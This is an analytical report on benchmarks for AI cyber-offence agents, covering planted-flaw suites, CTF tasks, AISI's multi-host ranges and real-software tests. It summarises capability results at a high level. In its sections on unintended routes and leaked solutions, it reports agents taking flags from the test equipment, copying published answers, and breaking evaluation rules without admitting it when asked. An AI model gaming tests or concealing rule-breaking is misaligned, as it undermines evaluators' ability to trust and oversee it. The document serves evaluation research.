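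Khare and colleagues also examined 20 of GPT-4's wrong answers on Juliet. The model misidentified where the data came from or where the program used it in two answers, and misjudged the code meant to clean the data in three. In 12, it was wrong about whether unsafe data could get through. GPT-4 could thus do much of the analysis correctly but fail at the final inference, and a yes-or-no score would not measure that partial ability.

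Answers reached through bad reasoning can also raise this kind of score. When Khare and colleagues asked GPT-4 only whether code was vulnerable, it named the right weakness type in just 41% of the Java samples and 29% of the C/C++ samples it flagged. *Beyond True or False* reports that models also often reach correct verdicts on real CVEs through flawed reasoning.

LineVul and the ROMEO detector are the main counterexamples to the proposed remedy. Both scored nearly perfectly on cleaned cases, but LineVul's ability disappeared on real functions. Their developers trained them on Juliet, whereas a general-purpose model has at most read it among a great deal of other code, so these results may not apply to general-purpose models. But if training on Juliet explains the scores, removing names isn't enough. The templates must also be new to the model, and new files from Juliet's existing generator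 would mostly reuse the old templates.

Khare and colleagues describe a program that sets a number to 2 and adds 1, which cannot overflow. GPT-4 and CodeLlama-13B reported an overflow anyway, while CodeLlama-7B correctly called the code safe. The smaller model may have worked out the sum, or it may have learnt that fixed values usually mark Juliet's harmless cases. A matching case that adds 1 to the largest possible integer would help to separate these explanations. It also uses a fixed value but does overflow, so getting both cases right requires some attention to what the program computes.

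Even real reasoning about short programs might not predict performance on ordinary software. Khare and colleagues' appendix allows a rough check. These are the average accuracies of seven of the larger models, all with the data-tracing prompt:

| Model | Three planted sets | Two sets of real functions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4 | 61.3% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 56.0% | 55.5% |
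| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51.3% | 54.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.7% | 53.0% |

The rank correlation is 0.5, compared with about zero for Li and colleagues' static analysers. With seven models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.9, and the accuracies on real functions are so close together that sampling error could reorder many of them. GPT-4 scored 18 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the planted sets but slightly lower on real functions.

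The real functions may have been an unfair test, because the models saw each one without the rest of its program. One function, for example, reads the next byte from a network packet, and a model can't tell from the function alone whether the pointer to that byte is valid. Juliet's cases contain nearly everything a reader needs, so part of the gap between scores on planted and real code comes from how much of the program the testers supplied.

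## How are exploitation ranges for AI agents built, and which weaknesses do they share with the older suites?

Researchers rarely, if ever, score exploitation agents on Juliet or the OWASP Benchmark. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 16 papers on attacks driven by language models, and neither suite appears among the test systems. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covered 81 papers on penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses), and neither suite is among the 19 benchmarks it found.

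The nearest exception, *A Preliminary Study on Using Large Language Models in Software Pentesting* (Shashwat, Hahn and colleagues, 2024), also tested flagging. The researchers ran what they called AI agents on the OWASP Benchmark, but the agents only read the source code and named the flaws. The researchers wrote extra instructions after studying the models' errors on a fifth of the cases, then tested the instructions on the rest. With these instructions, one version of GPT-4 Turbo matched or beat SonarQube in most categories. Some of the instructions were facts about the suite itself, such as which hashing algorithm its settings file selects, so the gain might not carry over to other programs.

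*Good News for Script Kiddies?* (2025) comes closer to using a suite like Juliet for exploitation. It tested language models on writing exploits for five small programs from SEED Labs, a set of university security exercises, and counted the errors that stopped each exploit from working. It also tested the models on copies of the programs with neutral variable and function names, in case they remembered published solutions.

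Juliet would make a poor target, because many of its flawed cases never visibly fail. The OWASP Benchmark's flaws are exploitable, but testers would have to add something for an agent to steal or change. Evaluators have built new targets instead.

### Three kinds of planted target

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks come from hacking competitions. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Ghanem (2025) explains that the player usually connects to a vulnerable server and exploits its flaws to find the flag. Because people had competed on Cybench's tasks, their difficulty could be measured by how long the fastest team took, and Juliet has no comparable measure. According to He and colleagues, these times varied 747-fold, and none of the models first tested solved a task that had taken people more than eleven minutes.

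Other targets are web applications written to be attacked. XBOW, a company that develops hacking agents, has published a set. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) compared agents on 22 of these challenges (nine easy, nine medium and four hard). The easiest require exploiting a single flaw, and the hardest require chaining several. XBOW's challenges are original, and the files contain a canary string, a unique marker meant to help AI developers keep them out of training data. This protects the test only if developers search for the marker and exclude the files that contain it.

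The third kind simulates a network of several machines. In AISI's "The Last Ones", for example, the agent attacks a simulated company. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The attack includes exploring the network, stealing credentials and moving between machines. The agent has standard hacking tools and starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in.

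Building such a range takes much more work than a CTF task, which typically needs only a few containers (lightweight, isolated software environments). Ghanem says AISI runs full virtual machines instead, because containers make it hard to include Windows or realistic network monitoring. AISI also designs each range as a whole, so that an attacker can learn about one machine from a document on another. Such connections are hard to produce with software that assembles ranges from a stock of flaws.

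### Scoring by outcome

A static analyser can be right fairly often on the OWASP Benchmark by guessing, because it only has to label each case, whereas an agent has almost no chance of guessing a long random flag. Outcome-based scoring also avoids disputes like SonarSource's over whether a piece of code is flawed, because a successful attack shows that it is.

A range can check whether an agent achieved a particular effect, instead of whether it found a flag. Ghanem's examples include getting data out of the network and changing the behaviour of simulated industrial equipment. Testers can also give credit for milestones, so that an agent that gets halfway scores more than one that makes no progress.

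Outcome-based scoring usually ignores false alarms, so the score resembles recall alone. The Youden index penalises a static analyser for each harmless case it flags, but most agent tests have no harmless targets and no penalty for failed attacks. In those tests, an agent that succeeds on its first attempt gets the same score as one that fails a hundred times first.

A captured flag also proves only that the agent obtained the flag, so someone has to read the record of the run to find out how.

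### Successes by unintended routes

Koyalwar's *Watching Agents Work* reports an audit of such records at ProjectDiscovery, a security company. He ran models from Anthropic and several open-weight models on 60 deliberately vulnerable web applications, six of which turned out to be broken. The agents received neither source code nor hints, and each deployment had a new flag.

Half of the successful runs departed from the intended path. Koyalwar reports that 27% used a different exploit from the planned one, but it is unclear whether he means 27% of all successes or of those that departed from the path. Six challenges could be solved without exploiting anything. In several runs the agent took the flag from the testing equipment instead of the target. Koyalwar checked a subset of runs for side channels and found that about a quarter of them got the flag through one.

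An agent that finds and exploits a flaw the designers overlooked has shown real offensive ability, perhaps more than one that follows the planned route, although it hasn't shown the skill the designers wanted to test. An agent that picks up an exposed flag has shown much less. A solve rate counts both kinds of success together with the intended solutions.

Koyalwar checked the runs largely by himself and from the models' visible reasoning, which Anthropic's models provide only in summary. A larger study reached a similar conclusion by a more systematic method. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four CTF collections, including Cybench. They used language models to label each step and looked for evidence of an attack before the flag appeared:

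| How the agent got the flag | Share of 1,056 recovered flags |
|---|---|
| After an attack visible in the record | 72.9% |
| By working it out in its reasoning, as a person confirmed | 10.9% |
| Without either kind of evidence | 16.2% |

The middle row arguably belongs with the successes, since a good player could solve some CTF tasks by reasoning. If so, about 84% of the flags were properly earned. Security researchers who rechecked a sample agreed with 93.5% of the labels for genuine solutions and 86.7% of those for flags that appeared without a demonstrated attack. Correcting the labeling errors would probably lower the 84% figure slightly, because genuine solutions are much more common.

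Most of the unsupported cases came from design faults. The flag was directly exposed in 151 cases, while the agent remembered it or looked it up in only 17. Exposed flags resemble the Juliet function names that contain "good" or "bad", because both let a model score without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Cybench had the highest share of unsupported flags (31%) and the lowest share of attempts that recovered any flag, so a hard test can still have many shortcuts.

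Counting only flags backed by a visible attack lowered each model's score by roughly 17 to 23 percentage points. The rank correlation between the original and corrected scores was 0.60. Two models can have changed places only if their original scores were within about five points of each other, because the largest and smallest corrections differ by only that much. The corrections therefore cast more doubt on the level of the scores than on large differences between models.

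Agents also sometimes break the rules of a test. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for rule-breaking in cyber evaluations had attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Koyalwar saw it most often on tasks with no solution, and thinks the agents mistook the testing equipment for part of the challenge. Designers can close some of these routes, and ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that CVE-Bench's designers did so.

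### Which of the old weaknesses remain?

Agent tests share five weaknesses with Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark, and outcome-based scoring fixes none of them completely:

| Weakness | Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark | Tests for agents | Effect of outcome-based scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws are guaranteed | About half the cases are flawed | Nearly every target has a way in | None |
| Tasks are isolated | Short, separate programs | Most tests use one machine at a time | None, though multi-host ranges help |
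| Designers choose the flaws | A few types dominate | Competition puzzles and Linux dominate | Unplanned flaws also earn credit |
| Noise and defenders are missing | Little surrounding code | Simple networks, little monitoring | None, unless alerts cost points |
| Solutions are public | Published answer key | Published walkthroughs | New flags stop an agent from reciting old ones |

An agent that knows a flaw exists has good reason to keep looking. A real attacker may face a system with no usable flaw, and part of the skill is deciding when to move on. Testers could include targets without usable flaws and let agents report that they found nothing, which would restore something like a false-positive rate.

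The guarantee matters less if the flaw is easy to find anyway, which may be the case on small planted targets. Koyalwar read the records of 54 failed runs. The agent failed to discover the flaw in only one of them, and in 46 it attacked the right flaw but could not complete the exploit. He concludes that the models know enough but struggle to act on their knowledge. Another explanation is that a small application built around one flaw leaves little to search.

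Results differ for recorded flaws in real software. The survey by He and colleagues cites an experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 such flaws when given their public descriptions, but only 7% without them. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but a 2026 benchmark in the same survey shows a similar gap. Agents completed 7.6% of its tasks when they had to find, trigger and patch a flaw, compared with 82.3% when they only had to write the patch. A planted web application could therefore be a reasonable test of exploitation but provide little evidence of how well agents find flaws.

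Designers also decide which skills an agent needs. Happe and Cito point out that a collection of 200 competition tasks from New York University had only 19 on attacking web applications. Such collections also include cryptography, forensics and reverse engineering (working out how a compiled program works). These tasks resemble the work of security researchers, whereas penetration testers more often look for misconfigured systems and use known flaws. Happe and Cito found no authoritative list of attack methods to check a test's coverage against. For Juliet, NSA could use a list of the 25 most dangerous software errors.

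Outcome-based scoring helps a little here, because an agent gets credit for any flaw it successfully exploits, including unplanned ones. But it can make a test narrower than its designers intended. In early work by Happe and Cito, models attacking a practice machine with many flaws kept using the same easy ones. Happe and his colleagues later built a separate machine for each type of flaw. This gave a score for each type but made the tasks more isolated.

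The lack of noise and defenders is a greater problem when testing agents than when testing static analysers, which only read code and face no opposition. Ghanem says that in CTF tasks every machine is usually visible to every other, and there are few false leads. Designers leave out exploration that human players would find boring, although agents might fail at it. Ghanem would also want to know early on whether an agent can avoid being noticed. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise calls for tests with active defenders.

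Even simple defences can change the results. He et al. describe a 2025 benchmark in which some targets had a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests. Every agent scored zero on those tasks. The models are now old, so current agents may not fail, but a test without firewalls could not have revealed the problem. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI has since built Zero Energy, a range with stronger security controls and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted way in.

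The last weakness is that solutions leak, because competition players often publish walkthroughs. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that at least 0.3% of its Cybench runs succeeded because the agent had found answers online. In one run that Milner and colleagues describe, a network fault kept the agent from reaching its target, but the test recorded a success because the agent found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag from it.

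Memorised solutions are harder to detect than online searches. A comparison of one agent's performance on a fixed CTF collection and in live competitions, cited by He and colleagues, found 71 cases in which the agent had recalled a flag from training. Removing them lowered the average success rate by 29%. Milner and colleagues' count of 17 remembered or looked-up flags among 1,056 suggests a much smaller problem, but their method can detect memorisation only when the agent produces the flag without an attack. If an agent remembers the steps from a walkthrough and carries them out, the run looks like a genuine solution.

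The same limit applies to Koyalwar's argument that his models were "not recalling this work" because each deployment had a new flag. A model can't reuse an old flag, but the method for obtaining the new one is the same. Happe and Cito suggest also randomising usernames, machine names, passwords and file paths. This would make it harder to replay a walkthrough exactly, but a model could still remember which kind of flaw to try, much as a detector can learn Juliet's templates after researchers have removed the names.

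### Single tasks and long chains

Multi-host ranges are the main remedy for the limits of isolated tasks, but they are worth the expense only if they measure something that single tasks miss. *CyScenarioBench*, from the AI testing company Irregular, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular says tests of single tasks therefore underestimate risk. But if models fail when they have to combine tasks, such tests seem more likely to overestimate what the models can do.

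The most detailed published results on long chains come from AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The paper compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on "The Last Ones" and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), the average number of steps completed on "The Last Ones" rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

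The best run on "The Last Ones" completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). But AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%). The remaining steps would take an expert longer on average, so the step count overstates how close the run came to completing the attack. The time estimate is uncertain, since AISI later put the total at 20 hours.

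A model's score on a long range also depends on its token budget. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. An attacker who used more tokens than the test allowed might therefore get further with the same model.

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTF tasks. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, completing 22 steps on average. It did not finish the industrial range, Cooling Tower, because it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems there, so we can tell little from this failure about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

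Nobody could have worked out the result on the range from the result on single tasks. Suppose each of the 32 steps were as hard as an expert-level CTF task and the agent had one independent try at each:

```
chance of finishing = 0.73^32 = about 1 in 24,000
```

Under the same assumptions, the agent would need a success rate of about 96% at each step to finish three times in ten. Evidently most of the steps were easier than the CTF tasks, or the agent recovered from its failures by trying again. A long chain tests recovery, memory and planning, and the importance of each depends on the range.

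Results from the following month show a clearer difference between the two kinds of test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest single tasks, which would take an expert 8 to 12 hours, every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, and the sixth after AISI removed a token limit. On "The Last Ones", however, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

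Both models scored at or near the maximum on the long single tasks, so these tasks could hardly separate them. The range left room for improvement, but it did not reliably separate the models either, because the difference between 6 and 3 successes out of 10 could easily be due to chance. The lower scores on "The Last Ones" may reflect its length as well as the need to combine different skills, since it would take a person longer than any of the single tasks. Newer models have generally done better on both kinds of test, so the two probably measure overlapping abilities.

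*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, by Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), describes a collection of cybersecurity tests. It compares four models from different companies on both Cybench and a set of ten cyber ranges. Two of the models, alias1 and alias0, come from the researchers' own company, Alias Robotics.

| Model | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 50% |
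| alias1 | 31% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 60% |
| alias0 | 14% | 30% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 on Cybench but lower on the ranges. This is weak evidence that the two tests measure different abilities, because the gap on the ranges appears to be a single range out of ten and the researchers used a different agent setup for each test. All four models did better on the ranges than on Cybench, so a range is not necessarily harder than a set of single tasks. At least four of the ten ranges are practice machines from VulnHub, a public collection, and have little in common with AISI's simulated company.

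CAIBench gives stronger evidence that knowing about security differs from being able to attack. It emphasises that models scored 70–89% on tests of knowledge but 20–50% on practical ones. Those percentages are hard to compare, partly because a model can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. Comparing models on the same tests avoids this problem. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 scored almost the same on one large set of questions (88% and 87%), but on Cybench Qwen3-32B scored 10% and GPT-5 scored 28%.

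CAIBench also includes contests in which each side attacks the other's machine while defending its own. Every minute, an automatic check tests whether the services still work, and a side loses points if it breaks its own. This format addresses the lack of defenders, although a match lasts only 20 minutes. GPT-5 won 40% of its matches, drew 40% and lost 20%. CAIBench treats win rates of 20–40% as a sharp drop from the scores on other tests, but a win rate depends on the opponent. Two equally good agents would each win at most half their matches against each other on average, however skilled they were.

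## Do agents that do well on planted ranges also do well against real systems?

Li and colleagues ran the same static analysers on planted and published flaws and found almost no relationship between the two rankings of the tools. A similar study of agents would score many models on both planted targets and real systems, but the published comparisons are much smaller. They suggest that better scores on planted tests usually go with better results on real software, but that the size of a gain on one poorly predicts the size of the gain on the other.

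Evaluators run real software and devices in their own laboratories rather than attack other people's systems. The flaws there were not planted, but usually nobody is defending the target, so even these tests only approximate a real attack.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Irregular has built both kinds of test and run two OpenAI models on each. Its planted test, CyScenarioBench, is based on real incidents. Irregular works out which decisions the attackers faced, then builds new networks in which the agent faces similar ones. Some include simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot have been trained on them, but admits that any scenario built this way involves "unavoidable artificiality".

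The other test, described in Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, uses real phones, routers, databases and other software. The agent gets a starting position and a goal, such as reading a protected file, and proves success by retrieving a hidden value. Irregular does not plant a flaw or choose the agent's route. But some challenges use old versions of software with known flaws, so a success does not always mean the agent discovered a new flaw.

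Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for both tests and for a third, the Atomic Challenges, a set of short, well-defined tasks:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 (15%) | 86 (38%) |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
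| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Atomic, simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra did better on both the planted scenarios in CyScenarioBench and the real systems in FrontierCyber. Its gain in percentage points was larger on CyScenarioBench (32, compared with 23 on FrontierCyber), but its proportional gain was larger on FrontierCyber, where its score multiplied by 2.5, compared with 2.2 on CyScenarioBench. Within FrontierCyber, the gains ranged from 15 points on Medium challenges to 49 on Easy ones, so no single planted score could have predicted them all.

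Nobody knows in advance how hard it is to break into a system with no planted flaw, so Irregular bases its difficulty labels on predictions from features such as the system's complexity and how closely researchers have already examined it. Both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard. The predictions were evidently poor for these two models, except on the Elite challenges. Irregular expects some such errors and adjusts its estimates after seeing how models perform.

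If two tests rank two models in the same order, that is weak evidence that one test predicts the other. Only two orders are possible, so unrelated tests would agree half the time. They would rank three models in the same order one time in six, and four models one time in 24.

A bigger problem is that Astra is a newer model from the same company and is probably better than Sol at most things, so a mathematics exam might well have ranked them in the same order. To find out whether planted cyber tests predict anything beyond general ability, evaluators would need models whose cyber scores are unusually high or low for their general ability, such as a model trained heavily on hacking competitions. That model might do well on CyScenarioBench and badly on FrontierCyber, which would show that the planted score overstated its ability against real systems.

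Planted tests can also mislead when a model already scores near the maximum. Sol did so in two of the three Atomic categories, so Astra could gain only 6 and 15 points in them, yet it scored more than twice as high as Sol on real systems. The Atomic scores alone would badly understate the improvement. In the third category, the two models scored about the same despite plenty of room for improvement, so Astra may be much better than Sol at breaking in but no better at hiding. FrontierCyber cannot confirm this, because Irregular has so far only proposed adding challenges in which the agent must avoid setting off alerts.

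Astra also found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system and one in a common browser's JavaScript engine. The testers had turned off the browser's sandbox, which limits what a compromised page can do. With the sandbox on, an attacker would normally need a second flaw to take over the browser. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own expert-led assessments did succeed against hardened software. The experts' help, the amount of computing time, or a different definition of "fully hardened" could explain the difference.

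### Zero Energy

AISI's Zero Energy range falls between a planted range and a real system. AISI built the network, as it did for "The Last Ones", but tried to make it secure and left no deliberate way in. It spent five months building the range with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

The range imitates a company that does commercially sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate Windows domains for corporate, management and research systems, and protections such as encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no password. AISI tells it to gain administrative control of the research systems and gives it no further guidance.

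| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

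Sol and GPT-6 Astra rank in the same order on Zero Energy as on Irregular's tests, but the gap between them is as large as it could be. This is partly because Zero Energy is a single target, so a slight improvement may take a model from failing every time to succeeding every time. FrontierCyber spreads its 226 challenges over many levels of difficulty, so a similar improvement raises the score more gradually. Having only one target also means that the solve rate on Zero Energy cannot separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, although the newer model was much faster.

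GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this network, so it would very likely succeed there most of the time (the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 74% to 100%). But repeated runs on one network give little evidence of how it would do on others, much as testing on 30 variants of one Juliet flaw gives little evidence about other flaws.

A mistake in the router's settings also gave the agents an advantage that AISI had not intended. They could make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, which let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into one of the outer machines. This was an organic flaw of a kind that real administrators also introduce, and exploiting it was a real achievement. However, the results do not show whether the models could have got through the outer defences as designed.

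Several other conditions favoured the attacker. Zorz lists these among the caveats in AISI's technical report:

- Automated software protected the individual machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to signs of an attack.
- AISI turned off a group of Windows protections for passwords and other secrets because they did not work well on the virtual machines it used.
- The systems lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards.

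A security team might have noticed an intruder during a 15-hour attack and shut it out, so the lack of defenders could matter more than the other two. But some differences from a real company probably made the attack harder. The network was small and had no real users or neglected old systems, which often give attackers an easier way in. It also lacked the cloud services that most organisations now use, so the test provides little evidence about attacks on those.

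AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which is the right way to measure what a model can do but doesn't show what an ordinary user could get it to do. In OpenAI's tests, where people try to talk a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The more capable model might therefore be less useful to an attacker who had to get past the safeguards, though a persistent attacker could still succeed.

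Despite these limits, Zero Energy comes closer than earlier ranges to testing for a novel attack on hardened targets, the second way a model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical capability. AISI said its results supported the Critical rating of both Astra models. It also observed the models forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen on its previous ranges. A range with a planted attack route may not bring out this behaviour, because an agent can succeed by finding the weakness and applying a known method.

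### Planted and organic flaws in the same applications

The cleanest way to compare the two kinds of flaw is to put both in the same programs and run the same agents on them, as Bundt and colleagues did for fuzzers. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, built a test that would allow this. It has 15 real web applications, including WordPress, with 110 flaws of three kinds:

| Kind of flaw | Number |
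|---|---|
| Planted | 36 |
| One-day (publicly known, but possibly still unpatched in some systems) | 56 |
| Zero-day | 18 |

Each of the six agents tested was built on a model from a different company. The agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best. It found and exploited an average of 16.1% of the flaws per attempt, and 31 of the 110 flaws (28%) in at least one of three attempts.

Liu and colleagues do not report separate scores for planted, one-day and zero-day flaws, though they could presumably calculate them, because their scoring software records which flaw an agent exploited. The published figures give only very wide ranges. GPT-5.5 found 31 flaws across 12 applications. Only 11 applications contain planted flaws, so at least one of the 31 must be organic. GPT-5.5 could therefore have found anywhere from 0 to 30 of the 36 planted flaws, and from 1 to 31 of the 74 organic ones.

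Even separate scores would need careful interpretation. LAVA's planted flaws were unusually easy for fuzzers to reach, but Liu and colleagues put theirs behind ordinary steps in the application so that an agent would have to explore, which may have made them harder to find than the organic flaws. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page and only 11% of those six away. A fair comparison would match planted and organic flaws by depth.

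Exploration was the agents' main weakness. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 which pages contained flaws, its average score doubled to 32.1%. Telling it the type of each flaw as well raised the score only to 33.0%. Koyalwar saw almost the opposite on small, deliberately vulnerable applications, where agents rarely failed to find the flaw. Such applications seem to leave out much of the difficulty of attacking real ones.

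The second half of the test consists of eight simulated company networks with 156 machines between them. The researchers arranged vulnerable services and exposed passwords into routes through each network, so these are planted targets, even though the software is mostly real. That makes it possible to compare six models on planted networks and on web applications in which two-thirds of the flaws are organic. The scores are averages over three attempts:

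| Model | Web applications | Planted networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

The rank correlation is 0.99, far higher than Li and colleagues' results imply for static analysers. It is better evidence than the comparison of Sol and Astra because the models come from six companies. But four of the models scored between 11% and 15% on the networks, so luck could easily have changed their order. If we use only the first of the three attempts, the correlation falls to 0.61, which six models could produce by chance. The web score also includes planted flaws, which we can't remove.

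The agents also found some flaws that were not in the answer key. GPT-5.5 found a real, previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media, but one discovery is not enough to rank models.

### Known flaws in real software

CyberGym and ExploitGym use recorded flaws in real software. They have an answer key, like a planted test, but the flaws are organic.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had tested. The agent gets the source code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. To check that the agent has triggered the right flaw, the testers run the input on the program as it was before and after the developers' repair. The input should cause an error only in the unrepaired version.

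Scores on the test were low at first but rose quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 initially did best on the full set, with 17.9%, and GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 flaws when it had more time to reason. *CyberGym*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's results on the benchmark, lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the scores predicted how well agents find new flaws. They ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the current versions of 431 projects without describing any flaw to them. GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. GPT-5 had also done better on the benchmark, and they concluded that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. This is another comparison of two models from one company, so it supports that conclusion no better than the results for Sol and Astra would. Agents also found 9 other zero-days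 while attempting the benchmark, for a total of 34.

CyberGym gives the agent a description of each flaw, which makes the benchmark much easier than a real search. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws when given descriptions but only 3.5% without them. An 83% score therefore doesn't mean a model would find 83% of the flaws in a program on its own.

ExploitGym starts where CyberGym ends, because the agent already has a triggering input and must turn it into an exploit. For *ExploitGym* (2026), Wang, Schiller and colleagues collected flaws from ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They first ran the agents with standard defences turned off and a limit of two hours per task. They then turned the defences on and repeated the tasks that each agent had solved:

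| Model | Solved without defences (of 898) | Still solved with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits and left the top three models in the same order, but widened the gaps. Without defences, Mythos Preview solved about three times as many tasks as GPT-5.4, and with them it solved 15 times as many. A range without realistic defences may therefore rank models correctly but understate how far the weaker ones would trail the best against a protected system.

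GPT-5.5 ranked below Mythos Preview overall but did better on the Linux kernel, both without defences (22 against 12) and with them (8 against 3). Which of the two is the more dangerous attacker could therefore depend on the target.

The scores above count only exploits that use the specified flaw. If we count every run in which the agent captured the flag, Mythos Preview has 226 successes and GPT-5.5 has 210. These totals are higher because both models often found another flaw that was easier to exploit. A real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so these totals, which are nearly equal, may better reflect offensive ability. However, some of the other flaws may have been known problems in old versions of the software, which a current system would not have.

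The three models tested in both ExploitGym and Liu and colleagues' test ranked in the same order, with GPT-5.5 first, Claude Opus 4.7 second and GLM-5.1 third, but the gaps between them were very different. On the web applications in Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 scored 16.1% and Opus 4.7 scored 14.5%, whereas on ExploitGym GPT-5.5 solved 17 times as many tasks as Opus 4.7. This is partly because Opus 4.7 often gave up early on ExploitGym after judging that the flaw was not exploitable, which is also why it solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6. An agent's score therefore depends on its persistence as well as its technical skill, and a planted test in which every task has a solution might reward persistence more than a real system would.

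### AISI's own cloud platform

AISI has also used AI models to look for flaws in a separate copy of its own research platform. The copy had the same defences as the live system but no real data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week search, in which its engineers assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

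The models found several serious flaws that AISI had not known about, including one that let a malicious user impersonate others. One model combined five steps to reach other users' work, at a cost of less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this route.

The methods differed in how many false alarms they produced. A model that only read the source code reported the most problems as serious, but many were minor or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort through them, so this method took the most human time, although it had seemed to require few resources. An agent that tested its ideas on the running system gave more reliable results. This supports scoring agent tests by outcome.

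The platform also had real monitoring. A basic commercial alerting system detected nothing, while a more advanced one flagged some of the agents' more aggressive behaviour. A score based only on reaching the goal would not reflect this difference.

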